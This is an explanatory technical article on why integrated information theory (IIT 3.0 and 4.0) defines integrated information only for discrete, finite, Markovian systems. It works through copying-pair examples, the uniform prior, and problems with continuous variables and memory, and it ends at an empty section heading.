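# Why IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 define integrated information only for discrete Markovian systems, and whether the units must be binary

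## What integrated information is and what must be known to compute it

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness first proposed in 2004 by Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It holds that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a physical system. In the theory, that structure has a number, and a higher number means more consciousness. The number is written Φmax in version 3.0 (2014) and Φ, the Greek capital phi, in version 4.0 (2023). In 2023 a number of scholars called the theory pseudoscience and others defended it, but that dispute doesn't affect what must be known to compute the number.

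That input is a table of probabilities, and not every system has one. Both versions define integrated information only for a system that has finitely many possible states and moves between them in separate steps, where the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. A voltage recorded from the brain is not in that form. Binary parts, each either on or off, are a convention of the worked examples and the software. The theory does not require them, although many summaries say it does.

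### From experience to a number

Integrated information is the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, motivated the idea with a photodiode and a camera. A photodiode in front of a blank screen can tell light from dark. It has two possible states, so entering one of them rules out a single alternative and yields 1 bit of information. A person who sees the same screen go dark rules out vastly more alternatives, including every frame of every film. But having many possible states cannot be enough for consciousness. If each of the million photodiodes in a one-megapixel camera's sensor chip has two states, the chip has 2^1,000,000 states, yet few people would call the camera conscious. The photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would work just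 as well if the chip were cut into a million pieces.

Later versions reach this idea more formally. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) begins with the claim that experience exists and then names five properties, the axioms, that it takes to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite (it has some contents and not others) and structured. On this view, someone who wakes up and sees a white wall and a bed has a unitary experience of the room, not one experience of the left half and another of the right.

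Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on whatever physical system underlies the experience. In IIT, something exists physically only if it has cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference", as judged by someone who can observe and manipulate it. The unity of experience, for example, becomes the requirement that a system's power over its own past and future must not reduce to the powers of two or more separate parts. IIT identifies the experience with the cause–effect structure of a system that meets all the requirements. People who accept the axioms can still doubt the step to the postulates, or this identity. The postulates introduce both the mathematics and the restrictions.

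### Φmax, φs and Φ

IIT 3.0 uses one quantity, Φ, both to identify the conscious system and to measure how much consciousness it has. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) take a candidate set of elements in its current state and calculate how much the state of each subset narrows down the set's possible past and future states. They keep the subsets whose constraint is more than the sum of what their parts contribute, which together form what they call a conceptual structure. They then cut the set in two by replacing the connections from one part to the other with noise, and measure how much the structure changes. The set's Φ is the smallest change that any such cut produces. Many overlapping sets will have a positive Φ, but only the one with the highest value, Φmax, counts as conscious.

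IIT 4.0 uses two numbers. The first, system integrated information (φs), is measured only for the system as a whole. A system's present state specifies one past state and one future state by making them more likely than chance, and φs is the part of that specification that is lost when the system is cut where the cut matters least. This value determines which units belong together. The journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of a network of three noisy units. The units a and B taken as a pair have φs = 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and a alone has 0.04. The third unit is excluded because the pair has the highest value.

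Φ is calculated only after the winning system has been identified. Within that system, every subset of units may specify its own cause and effect (a distinction), and distinctions may overlap (a relation). Each distinction and each relation has its own small φ, and Φ is the sum of these values. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but critical review from outside Tononi's group, describe the same division: φs is used to locate consciousness within a system, and Φ to measure its overall amount.

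The φs value of 0.17 above indicates that a and B form one system, but it does not measure how conscious that system is. Under IIT, a paper that reports only φs has therefore not reported the quantity of consciousness.

### The transition probability matrix

All these numbers are computed from only the system's current state and a table called the transition probability matrix (TPM). The TPM lists every state the system could be in now and, for each, the probability of every state it could be in one step later. What the units are made of and which physical laws they obey affect the numbers only through these probabilities.

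In this example, two units, A and B, copy each other, so at every step each takes the value the other had one step earlier. Each unit is either 0 or 1, so the pair has four joint states, written here with A first.

| Present state (AB) | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the probability of every possible next state, given one current state, so its entries must sum to 1. If the pair is in 01 now, it will be in 10 next with probability 1. The columns show which states could have come before. The column for 10 has its only nonzero entry in the row for 01, so a pair that is in 10 now must have been in 01 one step earlier.

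A column can also show several possible predecessors for a state. Balduzzi and Tononi used this copying pair, which they called a "couple", alongside a system of three AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs were on. In the gate system, the state 001 has one possible predecessor out of eight, so entering it generates 3 bits of what they called effective information. The state 000 has four possible predecessors, so entering it generates only 1 bit. The couple always generates 2 bits, because each of its states has one possible predecessor out of four. Turning a column into probabilities of past states requires a prior probability for each row. IIT assumes that all rows are equally likely, which is called the uniform prior.

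The entries can be probabilities between 0 and 1. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) studied a noisy version of the pair in which each copy succeeds with probability η. With η = 0.75, the row for 11 has 0.5625 under 11, 0.1875 under each of 01 and 10, and 0.0625 under 00.

The table also doesn't require the units to be binary. If A and B could each be 0, 1 or 2, the table would be larger, with nine rows and nine columns, but one would read it the same way. Ten binary units already have 1,024 joint states, so their table has more than a million entries.

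### Why the table has to come from intervention

Albantakis and colleagues want the probabilities in the TPM to describe what happens when someone puts the system into a state. The experimenter sets the units, lets the system run for one step and records the result, then repeats this for every state, many times each if the system is noisy. In the notation of causal modelling, p(u′ | do(u)) is the probability of the next state u′ after someone has imposed the state u. Without the "do", p(u′ | u) might only be how often u′ followed u in a recording.

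If the copying pair starts in 11, it stays there forever. If it starts in 01, it alternates between 01 and 10. A recording therefore shows only one or two of the table's four rows, no matter how long it runs or which state it starts from. A recording that shows only 11 turning into 11 would also look the same if each unit copied itself instead. In that case no connection would run between the units, so cutting them apart would change nothing and the pair as a whole would have φs = 0.

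Noise helps because a noisy pair eventually visits all its states, but a recording that covers only some of them can still fail to distinguish systems with different φs. Tanabe compared the two noisy pairs at η = 0.75 and showed that, from state 11, they give the same probability to every next state. Yet φs is about 0.658 for the pair whose units copy each other and 0 for the pair whose units copy themselves. The proof covers only that starting state. The full tables differ in the rows for 01 and 10, so a recording long enough to fill those rows would distinguish the two systems.

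A longer record does not correct for an outside influence. Suppose that A and B are not connected, and that an unrecorded third unit alternates between on and off and sets both of them at each step. The record of the pair reads 00, 11, 00, 11, so each state seems to cause the next. An experimenter can expose the mistake by setting the pair to 00 when it would otherwise have been 11. If the pair's state determined the next one, 11 would follow. But 00 follows, because the third unit was going to send 0 anyway.

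Intervention also fills in rows for states the system would never enter by itself, and IIT gives those rows the same weight as the rest. Albantakis and colleagues defend this by appealing to the system's "intrinsic perspective", arguing that what the system is should not depend on how often an observer finds it in a given state.

In April 2026, this line of thought led to a change in φs. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) consider a single unit that copies its own state without error. An experimenter can discover this rule by setting the unit to 1 and then to 0. Without intervention, however, a unit at 1 can only stay at 1, and they argue that a system with no alternatives of its own cannot make a difference to itself. They therefore added an upper bound on φs that falls to zero when the system's past and future states are certain.

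When the copying pair copies perfectly, the loss across its weakest cut is 2 ibits (the ibit is IIT's unit for these quantities). Its φs is therefore 2 ibits under the 2023 formula, but it is 0 under the revised one. Tanabe solved the case exactly and found that the revised φs peaks at about 0.747 ibits, when each copy succeeds roughly 77% of the time. A φs value for a deterministic system therefore means little unless one knows which formula produced it. Both formulas take the same kind of input, a TPM with discrete time, finitely many states and imposed starting points.

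### What the definitions assume, and what they leave open

IIT 4.0 sets out its assumptions in one short passage, which is the same in the preprint and in the journal version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. For a system U of n interacting units there are four:

- The system updates in discrete steps.
- Its state space, the set of all joint states of the units, is finite.
- The units are conditionally independent: given the preceding state of the whole system, the next state of one unit carries no further information about the next state of another. In symbols, p(u′ | u) = p(u′₁ | u) × p(u′₂ | u) × … × p(u′ₙ | u).
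- The description is complete. One can determine the probabilities for every state of the system, and they are the ones that intervention would give: p(u′ | u) = p(u′ | do(u)).

The notation p(u′ | u) implies that the next state depends only on the present one. This absence of memory, called the Markov property, is not listed separately.

Conditional independence makes it enough to know each unit's own probabilities. In the noisy copying pair, for example, the probability of going from 11 to 11 is 0.75 × 0.75. PyPhi, the Python package that IIT's developers use to compute these quantities, has a format based on this property. As described in PyPhi's *Transition probability matrix conventions*, the format has a row for each present state and a column for each unit, which holds the probability that the unit will be on. In this format, the copying pair needs eight numbers instead of sixteen.

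Of the four assumptions, completeness is probably the hardest to meet outside a simulation. Whoever writes a model network specifies its whole TPM, but nobody can put a brain into each of its possible states to measure its TPM. Albantakis and colleagues concede that in practice a causal model "will be neither complete nor atomic", meaning that it will leave things out and will not go down to the smallest units, and they apply their formulas only to very small simulated networks. Barrett and colleagues maintain that nobody has yet computed Φ for any real physical system.

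IIT 4.0 does not require units to be binary. It builds the system's state space by combining the state spaces of the individual units, and requires only that the result be finite. A neuron described as silent, firing slowly or firing in bursts meets this requirement as well as one described as on or off.

Some papers can give the impression that IIT requires binary units. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) starts from a system of "discrete interacting binary units" and then states the same four assumptions in nearly the same words. Here "binary" describes the model systems chosen for the study. Applied papers repeat this detail alongside the theory's assumptions. For example, *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* lists discrete time, the Markov property and states made up of binary variables, without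 indicating that the last has a different status. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a formal treatment from outside Tononi's group, correctly models IIT's networks as a Markov process with discrete time and discrete states, without mentioning two-valued units.

Integrated information has also been calculated for units with more than two states, so its definition does not require binary units. In *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (2020), Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, including Tononi, extended PyPhi, which had handled only binary elements, and analysed networks of units with three and four states.

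IIT 3.0 has no comparably tidy list. Oizumi and colleagues say they will consider discrete logic gates and simple threshold units, and they define the TPM as the result of "perturbing the system into all its possible states". This definition presupposes a finite set of states.

The restriction to discrete systems predates both IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0, and Balduzzi and Tononi included it in the title of their 2008 paper. They assumed that time passes in discrete instants, that each element has a finite repertoire of outputs, and that elements have no memory. The repertoire did not have to be binary, though in their examples it would "typically" consist of 0 and 1. Earlier work on the theory had used continuous variables, modeled as stationary Gaussian processes, whose statistics stay the same over time and whose equations can be solved by hand. Balduzzi and Tononi abandoned that approach because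 it left out time and the system's changing dynamics, and they wanted a measure that depends on the system's state at a given moment.

They promised a later extension to elements with memory, and said their framework could in principle apply to any kind of physical system. It can do so only if every physical system can be described faithfully with finitely many states and separate time steps. Barrett and colleagues doubt this, and argue that IIT would need to be reformulated in terms of continuous fields to fit with fundamental physics.

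## Calculating Φ, and why the states must be finite in number

The calculation starts by comparing the probability that a system's present state leads to a particular next state with the probability of reaching that next state by chance. IIT defines the chance probability as an average over every state the system could be in now, with each state weighted equally. In a system with four states, each has a weight of 1/4. The state space has to be finite mainly because infinitely many states cannot be given equal weights that add up to 1.

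### How strongly a state specifies its effect and its cause

Suppose that in the copying pair A is 1 and B is 0, so that the pair is in state 10. The next state is then certain to be 01. To see how likely 01 would be by chance, one averages the column for 01 in the TPM:

p(e) = (1/|Ω|) × Σ p(e | s)

Here e is the possible effect, |Ω| is the number of joint states, and the sum runs over every state s. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* calls this average the "unconstrained effect probability". The column for 01 has one 1 and three 0s, so the probability of 01 is 1/4.

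The intrinsic information (ii) that the present state s specifies about the effect e is

ii(effect) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

For the copying pair this is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 ibits. The logarithm, which IIT calls informativeness, measures how far the present state raises the probability of the effect above chance. The factor in front, called selectivity, is the probability of the effect given the present state, and it lowers the result when the present state could lead to several different next states. One calculates ii for every possible effect, and the state with the highest value is the effect the system "specifies".

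The cause side runs the same comparison backwards. The TPM gives the probability of the present state for each possible past state, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each past state given the present one. Bayes' rule needs a prior, and IIT again gives every past state the weight 1/|Ω|. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

p(c | s) = p(s | c) / Σ p(s | c′)

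where c is the possible cause and the sum runs over all possible past states c′. The intrinsic cause information is then

ii(cause) = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

where p(s) is the average probability of the present state over all past states. For the copying pair in state 10, the only possible past state is 01. Its probability is 1, the chance of reaching 10 is 1/4, and the result is again 2 ibits.

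The two sides agree here because every state of the pair has exactly one successor and one predecessor. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) gives examples with four binary units, and therefore 16 joint states. When the network is deterministic and each state has one predecessor, ii is log₂ 16, or 4 ibits, on both sides. When one unit goes to its expected value with a probability of only 0.6, both values drop to 1.95, less than half, although the other three units work as well as before. The drop is this large because the selectivity factor, 0.6, multiplies the whole logarithm.

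In another variant, two units follow the same rule. The network is still deterministic, but two past states can now lead to the present one. Each has a probability of 1/2, and the chance of reaching the present state doubles to 1/8, so ii on the cause side is 1/2 × log₂ 8, or 1.5 ibits. On the effect side it is log₂ 8, or 3 ibits.

If the copying pair were part of a larger network, one would have to deal with the other units before doing this calculation. For effects, IIT 4.0 holds them in their current state. For causes, it averages over the states they could have been in one step earlier. The weights in this average again come from a uniform prior, updated on the current state.

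### Cutting the pair

The next step is to measure how much of this specification depends on the units working together. IIT cuts a connection by replacing it with noise, so the receiving unit's probabilities become an average over all the values the input could have had, again with equal weights.

Suppose one severs the connection from A to B while the pair is in state 10. Without the cut, B would copy A's 1. With it, B is equally likely to become 0 or 1. A still copies B's 0. The probability of 01 therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is

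φ(effect) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) ] = 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit

The same cut halves the probability that the past state 01 leads to the present state 10, so the loss on the cause side is also 1 ibit. IIT takes the smaller of the two losses, which here is 1 ibit.

IIT compares cuts by dividing each one's loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system of the same units. We therefore can't yet conclude that φs = 1 just because no cut of the pair causes a smaller loss. Marshall and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss equals the number of possible connections that the cut severs. Without the division, the search would tend to favour cuts that sever few possible connections, such as splitting off a single unit. With it, the search can find a cut between two large groups of units that are joined by only a few actual connections.

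The pair has three possible cuts:

| Connections severed | Loss (ibits) | Possible connections severed | Loss after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three cuts tie after division. Tanabe points out, in a proof for the state 11, where the arithmetic is the same, that IIT breaks such ties by choosing the cut with the largest loss before division. The "minimum partition" of the copying pair is therefore the cut that severs both connections, and φs is 2 ibits under the 2023 formulas. Working the example by hand without the tie rule gives half that value.

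The same calculation applies to the noisy pair. When each copy succeeds with probability 0.75, the pair stays in state 11 with probability 0.5625. Cutting both connections reduces this to the chance value of 0.25. The loss is 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 ÷ 0.25), which gives Tanabe's figure of 0.658.

The upper bound that Mayner and colleagues added in 2026 is a redefined ii, the smaller of two quantities. The first is the old ii, which they rename "intrinsic specification". The second is "intrinsic differentiation", −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the specified state. For the perfect copying pair, p is 1 and −log₂ 1 is 0, so the revised φs is 0. For the noisy pair, −log₂ 0.5625 is about 0.83, which is more than 0.658, so φs is unchanged. Chance is still an average over all states with weight 1/|Ω|.

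Calculating Φ, the sum over distinctions and relations, requires repeating the same arithmetic for each subset of the system's units to find what that subset specifies, again averaging uniformly over the units outside it. Take unit A on its own. Because A is 1, B is certain to be 1 next, whereas the probability by chance is 1/2. Under the 2023 formulas, this effect has a value of 1 ibit. The corresponding cause also has a value of 1 ibit, since A can be 1 now only if B was 1 before.

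### The same prior in IIT 3.0

IIT 3.0 has different formulas but starts from the same place. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, rewrote its calculation so that everything follows from one joint distribution over two successive moments:

p(past, present) = p_u(past) × p(present | past)

The second factor is the TPM. The first, p_u, stands for maximum uncertainty about the past, and when the states are finite in number it is the uniform distribution. In the copying pair, four combinations of past and present are possible and each has probability 1/4. If the present state is 10, only one of them remains, the one with 01 in the past. Dividing its 1/4 by the total of 1/4 gives the past state 01 a probability of 1, as before. (IIT 3.0 then measures how far apart two distributions are, which raises a separate problem when units have more than two states.)

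Krohn and Ostwald wanted a version of the theory that researchers could eventually apply to brain recordings. Oizumi and colleagues' procedure sets the system to each of its states, which is impossible for continuous variables because they have infinitely many states. So Krohn and Ostwald dropped these interventions. They proposed fitting a probabilistic model to the data and deriving the joint distribution from it.

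This removes the experimenter's need to set the system to infinitely many states, but the mathematical problem remains. The formula still contains p_u, which requires a uniform distribution, and an unbounded continuous variable has none. Correlations in a recording can also appear as causal links in the model fitted to it.

The 2008 version of the theory used the same prior. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) said they designed new measures because that version was limited to discrete, memoryless systems.

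### Why a continuous variable has no uniform prior

Probabilities must add up to 1, so a variable that can take any real value cannot have a uniform distribution. The density would have to be the same everywhere, and over an infinite range a constant density adds up to infinity if it is positive and to zero if it is zero.

The same argument applies to whole numbers. A counter of how many times a neuron has ever fired has separate, countable states, but it has no largest count, so the counts cannot all be equally likely. "Discrete" is therefore a slightly loose name for the restriction, which requires the number of states to be finite.

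Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, made this one of three objections to IIT 3.0. Their example is a neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane. It is the natural variable for describing a neuron's activity, but nobody can state precise absolute limits for it. They add that the problem affects any system whose variables follow a Gaussian or exponential distribution, since these have no upper limit. They exempt variables whose range is closed and bounded. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues repeated the objection against IIT 4.0 and extended it to local field potentials, the voltages that an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue.

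Statisticians do use flat priors over infinite ranges. These "improper" priors don't add up to 1, but Bayes' rule often gives a sensible answer anyway, because the weight cancels. It cancels in the cause probability p(c | s) above, which contains no |Ω|, but not in the comparison with chance. As the range grows, the chance of any particular state shrinks towards zero, and the logarithm grows without limit.

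If one imposes limits on the voltage, the answer depends on those limits. Suppose a researcher records the membrane potential to the nearest millivolt, and that in one step it is equally likely to move to any of ten values near its present one. If the researcher allows a range of 200 millivolts, the chance probability of each value is about 1/200 (ignoring what happens at the edges), and ii is 0.1 × log₂ 20, or 0.43 ibits. If the range is 2,000 millivolts, ii is 0.1 × log₂ 200, or 0.76 ibits. The neuron behaves identically in both cases and never goes near the extra values. A recording amplifier has hard limits, but they are properties of the amplifier rather than the neuron.

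A bounded variable does have a uniform distribution, but that distribution depends on the scale used to measure the variable. For example, if a signal's amplitude lies between 0 and 1, so does its power, which is the square of the amplitude. The probability that the amplitude is below 1/2 is 1/2 if all amplitudes are equally likely, but 1/4 if all powers are, because an amplitude of 1/2 is a power of 1/4. A unit that copies its own value exactly and is now in the lower half of its amplitude range is certain to stay there. Measured against those probabilities, that certainty amounts to 1 bit if amplitude is uniformly distributed and 2 bits if power is. There is no general physical reason to prefer amplitude to power, or a neuron's firing rate to the interval between its spikes.

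Dividing the range into bins makes this choice less obvious but doesn't remove it, because the choice of bins determines the prior. Ten bins of equal width in amplitude each get a weight of 1/10, and so do ten bins of equal width in power, but the two sets divide the range at different points. IIT's rule is to prefer the bins that give the highest φs, but this rule works only if there is a highest value.

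### Why IIT does not use the observed distribution

IIT gives every state equal weight, including states the system never enters, rather than weighting each state by how often the system is in it. It justifies this by appealing to the system's intrinsic perspective. Marshall and colleagues add that only a uniform distribution over interventions captures the system's full power to cause and be affected. Several measures designed for continuous signals use the observed distribution instead, which a recorded voltage always has, whatever its range.

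Using the observed distribution instead of a uniform prior would make the copying pair's ii depend on the state it started in, although its wiring never changes. With a uniform prior, ii is 2 ibits in every state. If the pair starts in 10, it spends half its time in 01, so under the observed distribution the chance of 01 is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and ii falls to 1 ibit. If it starts in 11, it stays there, so the chance of 11 is 1 and ii is 0.

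Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to measure. A physiologist may find it quite reasonable that a system stuck in one state scores 0.

Barrett and Mediano, who criticize the formula, agree with its defenders on this point. They argue that the maximum entropy distribution is the only prior available to the theory, because any other would depend on arbitrary information that the observer holds. They also make the more practical argument that a system's statistics could change the moment a recording stops, so nobody could be sure of having recorded everything the system might do.

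The same objection rules out using a Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance and is defined on an unbounded range. Using it would require a value for the variance, which can only be obtained by observing the system.

At least one paper, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, proposes a different prior, derived from the system's own dynamics. It weights each state by how uncertain the next state is, so a state with many likely successors counts for more than a state with one. This spreads the probability evenly over the possible transitions instead of over the states. The prior needs no observer, but it doesn't seem to help with an unbounded variable. If the noise is equally large everywhere, as in a simple random walk, all states get the same weight and the prior is uniform again.

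### Whether finer bins solve the problem

Physicists and engineers usually handle a continuous quantity by dividing it into small steps, calculating, and then making the steps smaller until the answer stops changing. If ii converged in this way, one could define its value for a continuous variable as the limit, and the restriction to finite states would be only a technicality.

We can test this by applying the 2023 formula to two simple units, each with a value in a bounded range divided into k equal bins. The first unit copies its value exactly, so its next bin has a probability of 1, compared with 1/k by chance, and ii is log₂ k. The second unit is noisy, staying within the same tenth of the range but moving at random inside it. Each of the k/10 bins in that tenth then has a probability of 10/k, compared with 1/k by chance, so ii is (10/k) × log₂ 10.

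| Number of bins (k) | ii of the exact copier (ibits) | ii of the noisy unit (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.03 |

With ten bins, the two units look the same. As the bins get finer, the value for the exact copier grows without limit and the value for the noisy unit shrinks towards zero, so neither gives a usable answer for the continuous variable.

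The noisy unit fails because of selectivity. Its informativeness stays at log₂ 10, or 3.32, however many bins there are, because being in a particular tenth makes each bin there ten times as likely as chance. But IIT multiplies this by the probability of a single bin, which approaches zero as the bins shrink, so the product does too. The same will happen to any unit whose noise is spread smoothly over a range of values. Adding up the contributions of all the bins in the tenth would give 3.32 at every k. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which the 2008 version of the theory used. IIT 4.0 uses a single bin instead because its axioms include the claim that every experience is specific, from which it derives the requirement that the system pick out one state.

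Under the 2026 revision, the exact copier now gets 0 at every k, since it is perfectly predictable. The noisy unit gets 0 with ten bins, where its next bin is certain, and then 0.33 and 0.03 as before. But the revision does not limit how high ii can go. Mayner and colleagues consider a system that goes to one particular state with probability p and otherwise to any of the others with equal probability. They find that the highest ii attainable by adjusting p keeps rising with the number of states. Their example is a network of binary units, but the formula depends only on the number of states, so it applies equally to one unit with k bins. The highest values are about 1.07, 1.63 and 2.00 ibits for 10, 100 and 1,000 bins. This growth is very slow and requires a different p each time. For any fixed p, ii levels off at −log₂ p.

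Such a unit would be physically odd, because it would have to land on one exact value with substantial probability however finely one measures. A perfect copier with a million distinguishable values would be odd too. Real units have noise, and for them the 2023 formula behaves more reasonably than the table suggests. With two bins, the noisy unit scores 1 ibit, because it never leaves its half of the range. It scores 2.32 ibits with five bins, 3.32 with ten, and 1.66 with twenty. The value peaks when the bins are as wide as the noise, so a rule that selects the bins with the highest value would have a maximum to select, at least for this unit.

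Nobody has shown that this holds in general. Barrett and Mediano argued in 2019 that rescuing Φ by using only finite sets of states would require a proof that its value always has an upper bound, however one divides up the variables. They pointed to Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how quickly a system generates new information, as a possible model. This entropy is also defined as the highest value over all ways of dividing up the states, and is well-defined for every ergodic system, meaning one whose long-run averages don't depend on where it starts. Barrett and colleagues still described the question as open in 2026.

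The arithmetic above answers the question only for ii, which has no upper bound for an exact copier under the 2023 formula. In a copying pair whose units have k values each, severing one connection also loses log₂ k, so losses across a cut can grow in the same way. Neither calculation gives Φ, which also depends on which units end up in the system and on how many distinctions and relations they form. A proof would have to account for how all of these change as the bins get finer.

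## Checking for memory and for simultaneous coupling

A system with finitely many states may lack the Markov property, in which case it has no TPM. A system that has the Markov property may still lack conditional independence. A brain recording can violate either condition, and a researcher can still count its transitions and fill in a table that looks normal.

### A unit that repeats its state of two steps ago

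Suppose a single binary unit's next value is always the value it had one step ago. If it was 1 and is now 0, it will be 1 next. The unit therefore stays constant if its previous and present values are equal, and alternates between 0 and 1 if they differ.

The row for a present value of 1 has no unique entries, because the next value depends entirely on the previous one, which the row leaves out. If the previous value was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of another 1 is 1/2. But suppose a researcher restarts the unit many times, and nine runs out of ten happen to begin with two equal values. Those runs stay constant and the others alternate, so in the pooled record a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.9. The unit obeys the same rule in both cases. In general,

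p(next | present) = Σ p(next | present, past) × p(past | present)

where the sum runs over all possible pasts. The last factor describes the unit's history, and the TPM has no place for it.

Intervention doesn't supply the missing factor, because setting the unit to 1 now doesn't change its previous value. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) explain in *PyPhi* that IIT makes all states at the start of a step equally likely partly to exclude influences from earlier steps. This works if an older state can affect the outcome only through the states in between, but here the older state acts directly.

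The usual remedy is to include the earlier value in the state. Let A be the unit's present value and B its previous one. At the next step, A takes B's value because of the two-step rule, and B takes A's because the present value has become the previous one. The result is the copying pair, whose table has no gaps.

Whether B counts as a unit is a question about the device. IIT's units must be things that someone can observe and manipulate, so B qualifies if, say, a capacitor holds the earlier value. If the capacitor exists but lies outside the system under analysis, IIT 4.0 fixes it at its current value when calculating effects. A then moves to that value whatever its own value is, so A alone specifies nothing. Under the 2023 formula, one device has given several answers:

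| Units in the system | Assumption about the earlier value | ii about the effect (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0 |
| A | Same as the present value in 90% of cases | 0.76 |
| A | Held by an outside unit at its current value | 0 |
| A and B | Part of the system's state | 2 |

Adding past values quickly increases the computation required. If n binary units have a memory of m steps, the enlarged system has 2^(n×m) states. Three units with a memory of ten steps give more than a billion states.

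### How a threshold creates memory

A record can have a memory even when the system behind it has none. For example, a unit might cycle through four states, 0→1→2→3→0. Each state has exactly one successor, so the unit is memoryless and its ii is 2 ibits. If a researcher binarises it with a threshold between 1 and 2, so that 0 and 1 read as "low" and 2 and 3 as "high", the resulting record has a memory.

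The record is now low, low, high, high, low, low. A low reading can be followed by either a low or a high, depending on the reading before it. A low that follows a high comes from state 0, so the next reading is low. A low that follows another low comes from state 1, so the next reading is high. Each reading is the opposite of the one two steps earlier, which is almost the rule of the unit above.

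Counting only the transitions shows that low and high each follow low half the time, and each follow high half the time. Every entry in the table is 1/2 and ii is 0, so a completely predictable unit appears random.

Some ways of merging states keep the record memoryless. If 0 and 2 count as one state and 1 and 3 as the other, the two merged states alternate. A grouping always preserves the Markov property if states in the same group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Grouping 0 with 1 fails this test because 0 always moves to a low state and 1 never does. No single threshold can produce the grouping that works, because it puts 0 with 2 but leaves out 1, which lies between them.

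Oscillating signals are especially prone to this problem. An oscillating voltage passes through the same value while rising and while falling. Thresholding records whether the voltage is above a set level, but not which way it is moving.

### The thresholded random walk

One extra step of history is enough to predict the ring, but Barrett and Mediano give an example for which no fixed number of steps is enough. A quantity S moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step. This random walk is itself memoryless. A binary reading X is 1 when S is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

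The probability that a 1 follows a 1 depends on how far S is above the threshold. From θ+1, S drops to θ half the time, and X becomes 0. From any higher position, S can't reach θ in one step, so X stays at 1. The entry in the table could therefore be anything from 1/2 to 1, depending on how likely S is to be at θ+1. A uniform prior can't determine the entry, because the walk has infinitely many positions.

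X has memory because, when its present reading is 1, the probability that the next is also 1 depends on earlier readings. When X has just changed from 0 to 1, S must be at θ+1, so the next reading is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, S must have moved to θ+2, and the next reading is certain to be 1. After that third 1, S is equally likely to be at θ+1 or θ+3, so the probability of another 1 is 3/4.

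Barrett and Mediano consider a general repair, which is to replace the present state with the last k states, make all of these independent and equally likely, and check whether the result converges as k grows. Two states are enough for a unit with a two-step memory, but Barrett and Mediano argue that the repair fails for systems that are not ergodic. In the random walk, the set of positions that S could have reached keeps growing with the length of the history, so the distribution never converges.

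That argument applies to the table as a whole. An individual record can still yield a definite probability, because any crossing of the threshold shows exactly where S was at that moment. The repair also gives weight to histories that cannot happen, a problem Barrett and Mediano don't mention. S enters the upper region at θ+1 and can only leave from θ+1, so it always stays there for an odd number of readings. The sequence 0, 1, 1, 0 is therefore impossible, and the walk provides no probabilities for what would follow it.

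Barrett and Mediano argue that the random walk matters, even though real voltages do not wander without limit, because IIT uses whichever units, states and time step give the highest value of integrated information. Applying this rule means evaluating every option, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that a single option with memory leaves the calculation undefined. That conclusion seems premature, because IIT 4.0 already requires a complete description of the system, which one could read as excluding any description with memory from the comparison. This reading would have a serious drawback, though, if it excluded the neuron-level descriptions to which people hope to apply the theory.

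### Whether memory is always stored in the present

IIT's defenders argue more fundamentally that whatever a system remembers must be physically present in it now, because a past event that has left no trace cannot affect the future. On this view, a description with memory is missing some units, and adding them will make it memoryless, as adding B did.

This answer rests on an assumption in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that one should in principle be able to account for everything through conditional probabilities between the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, recent formulations of IIT treat fundamental causal events as Markovian but allow that their physical manifestations may not be. *To be or to know?* (Albantakis, 2022), a commentary on Merker and colleagues' critique of IIT, likewise locates the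 information that a system specifies about itself in the system's current state.

The answer fits classical physics well. The positions and velocities of all the particles in an isolated system determine what happens next, so its earlier history adds no information. But the answer is little help for calculating Φ, because it requires a table detailed enough that the memory disappears. Nobody has such a table for a single neuron, let alone a brain.

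Barrett and colleagues suspect that the only solution may be to remove past and future states from the calculation. IIT would then work from the geometrical and topological structure of the system at one instant. They accept that this could look like a considerable change to the theory, since it would emphasize causal mechanisms less. A system would still need complex mechanisms to reach complex configurations, however.

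### Using whole trajectories

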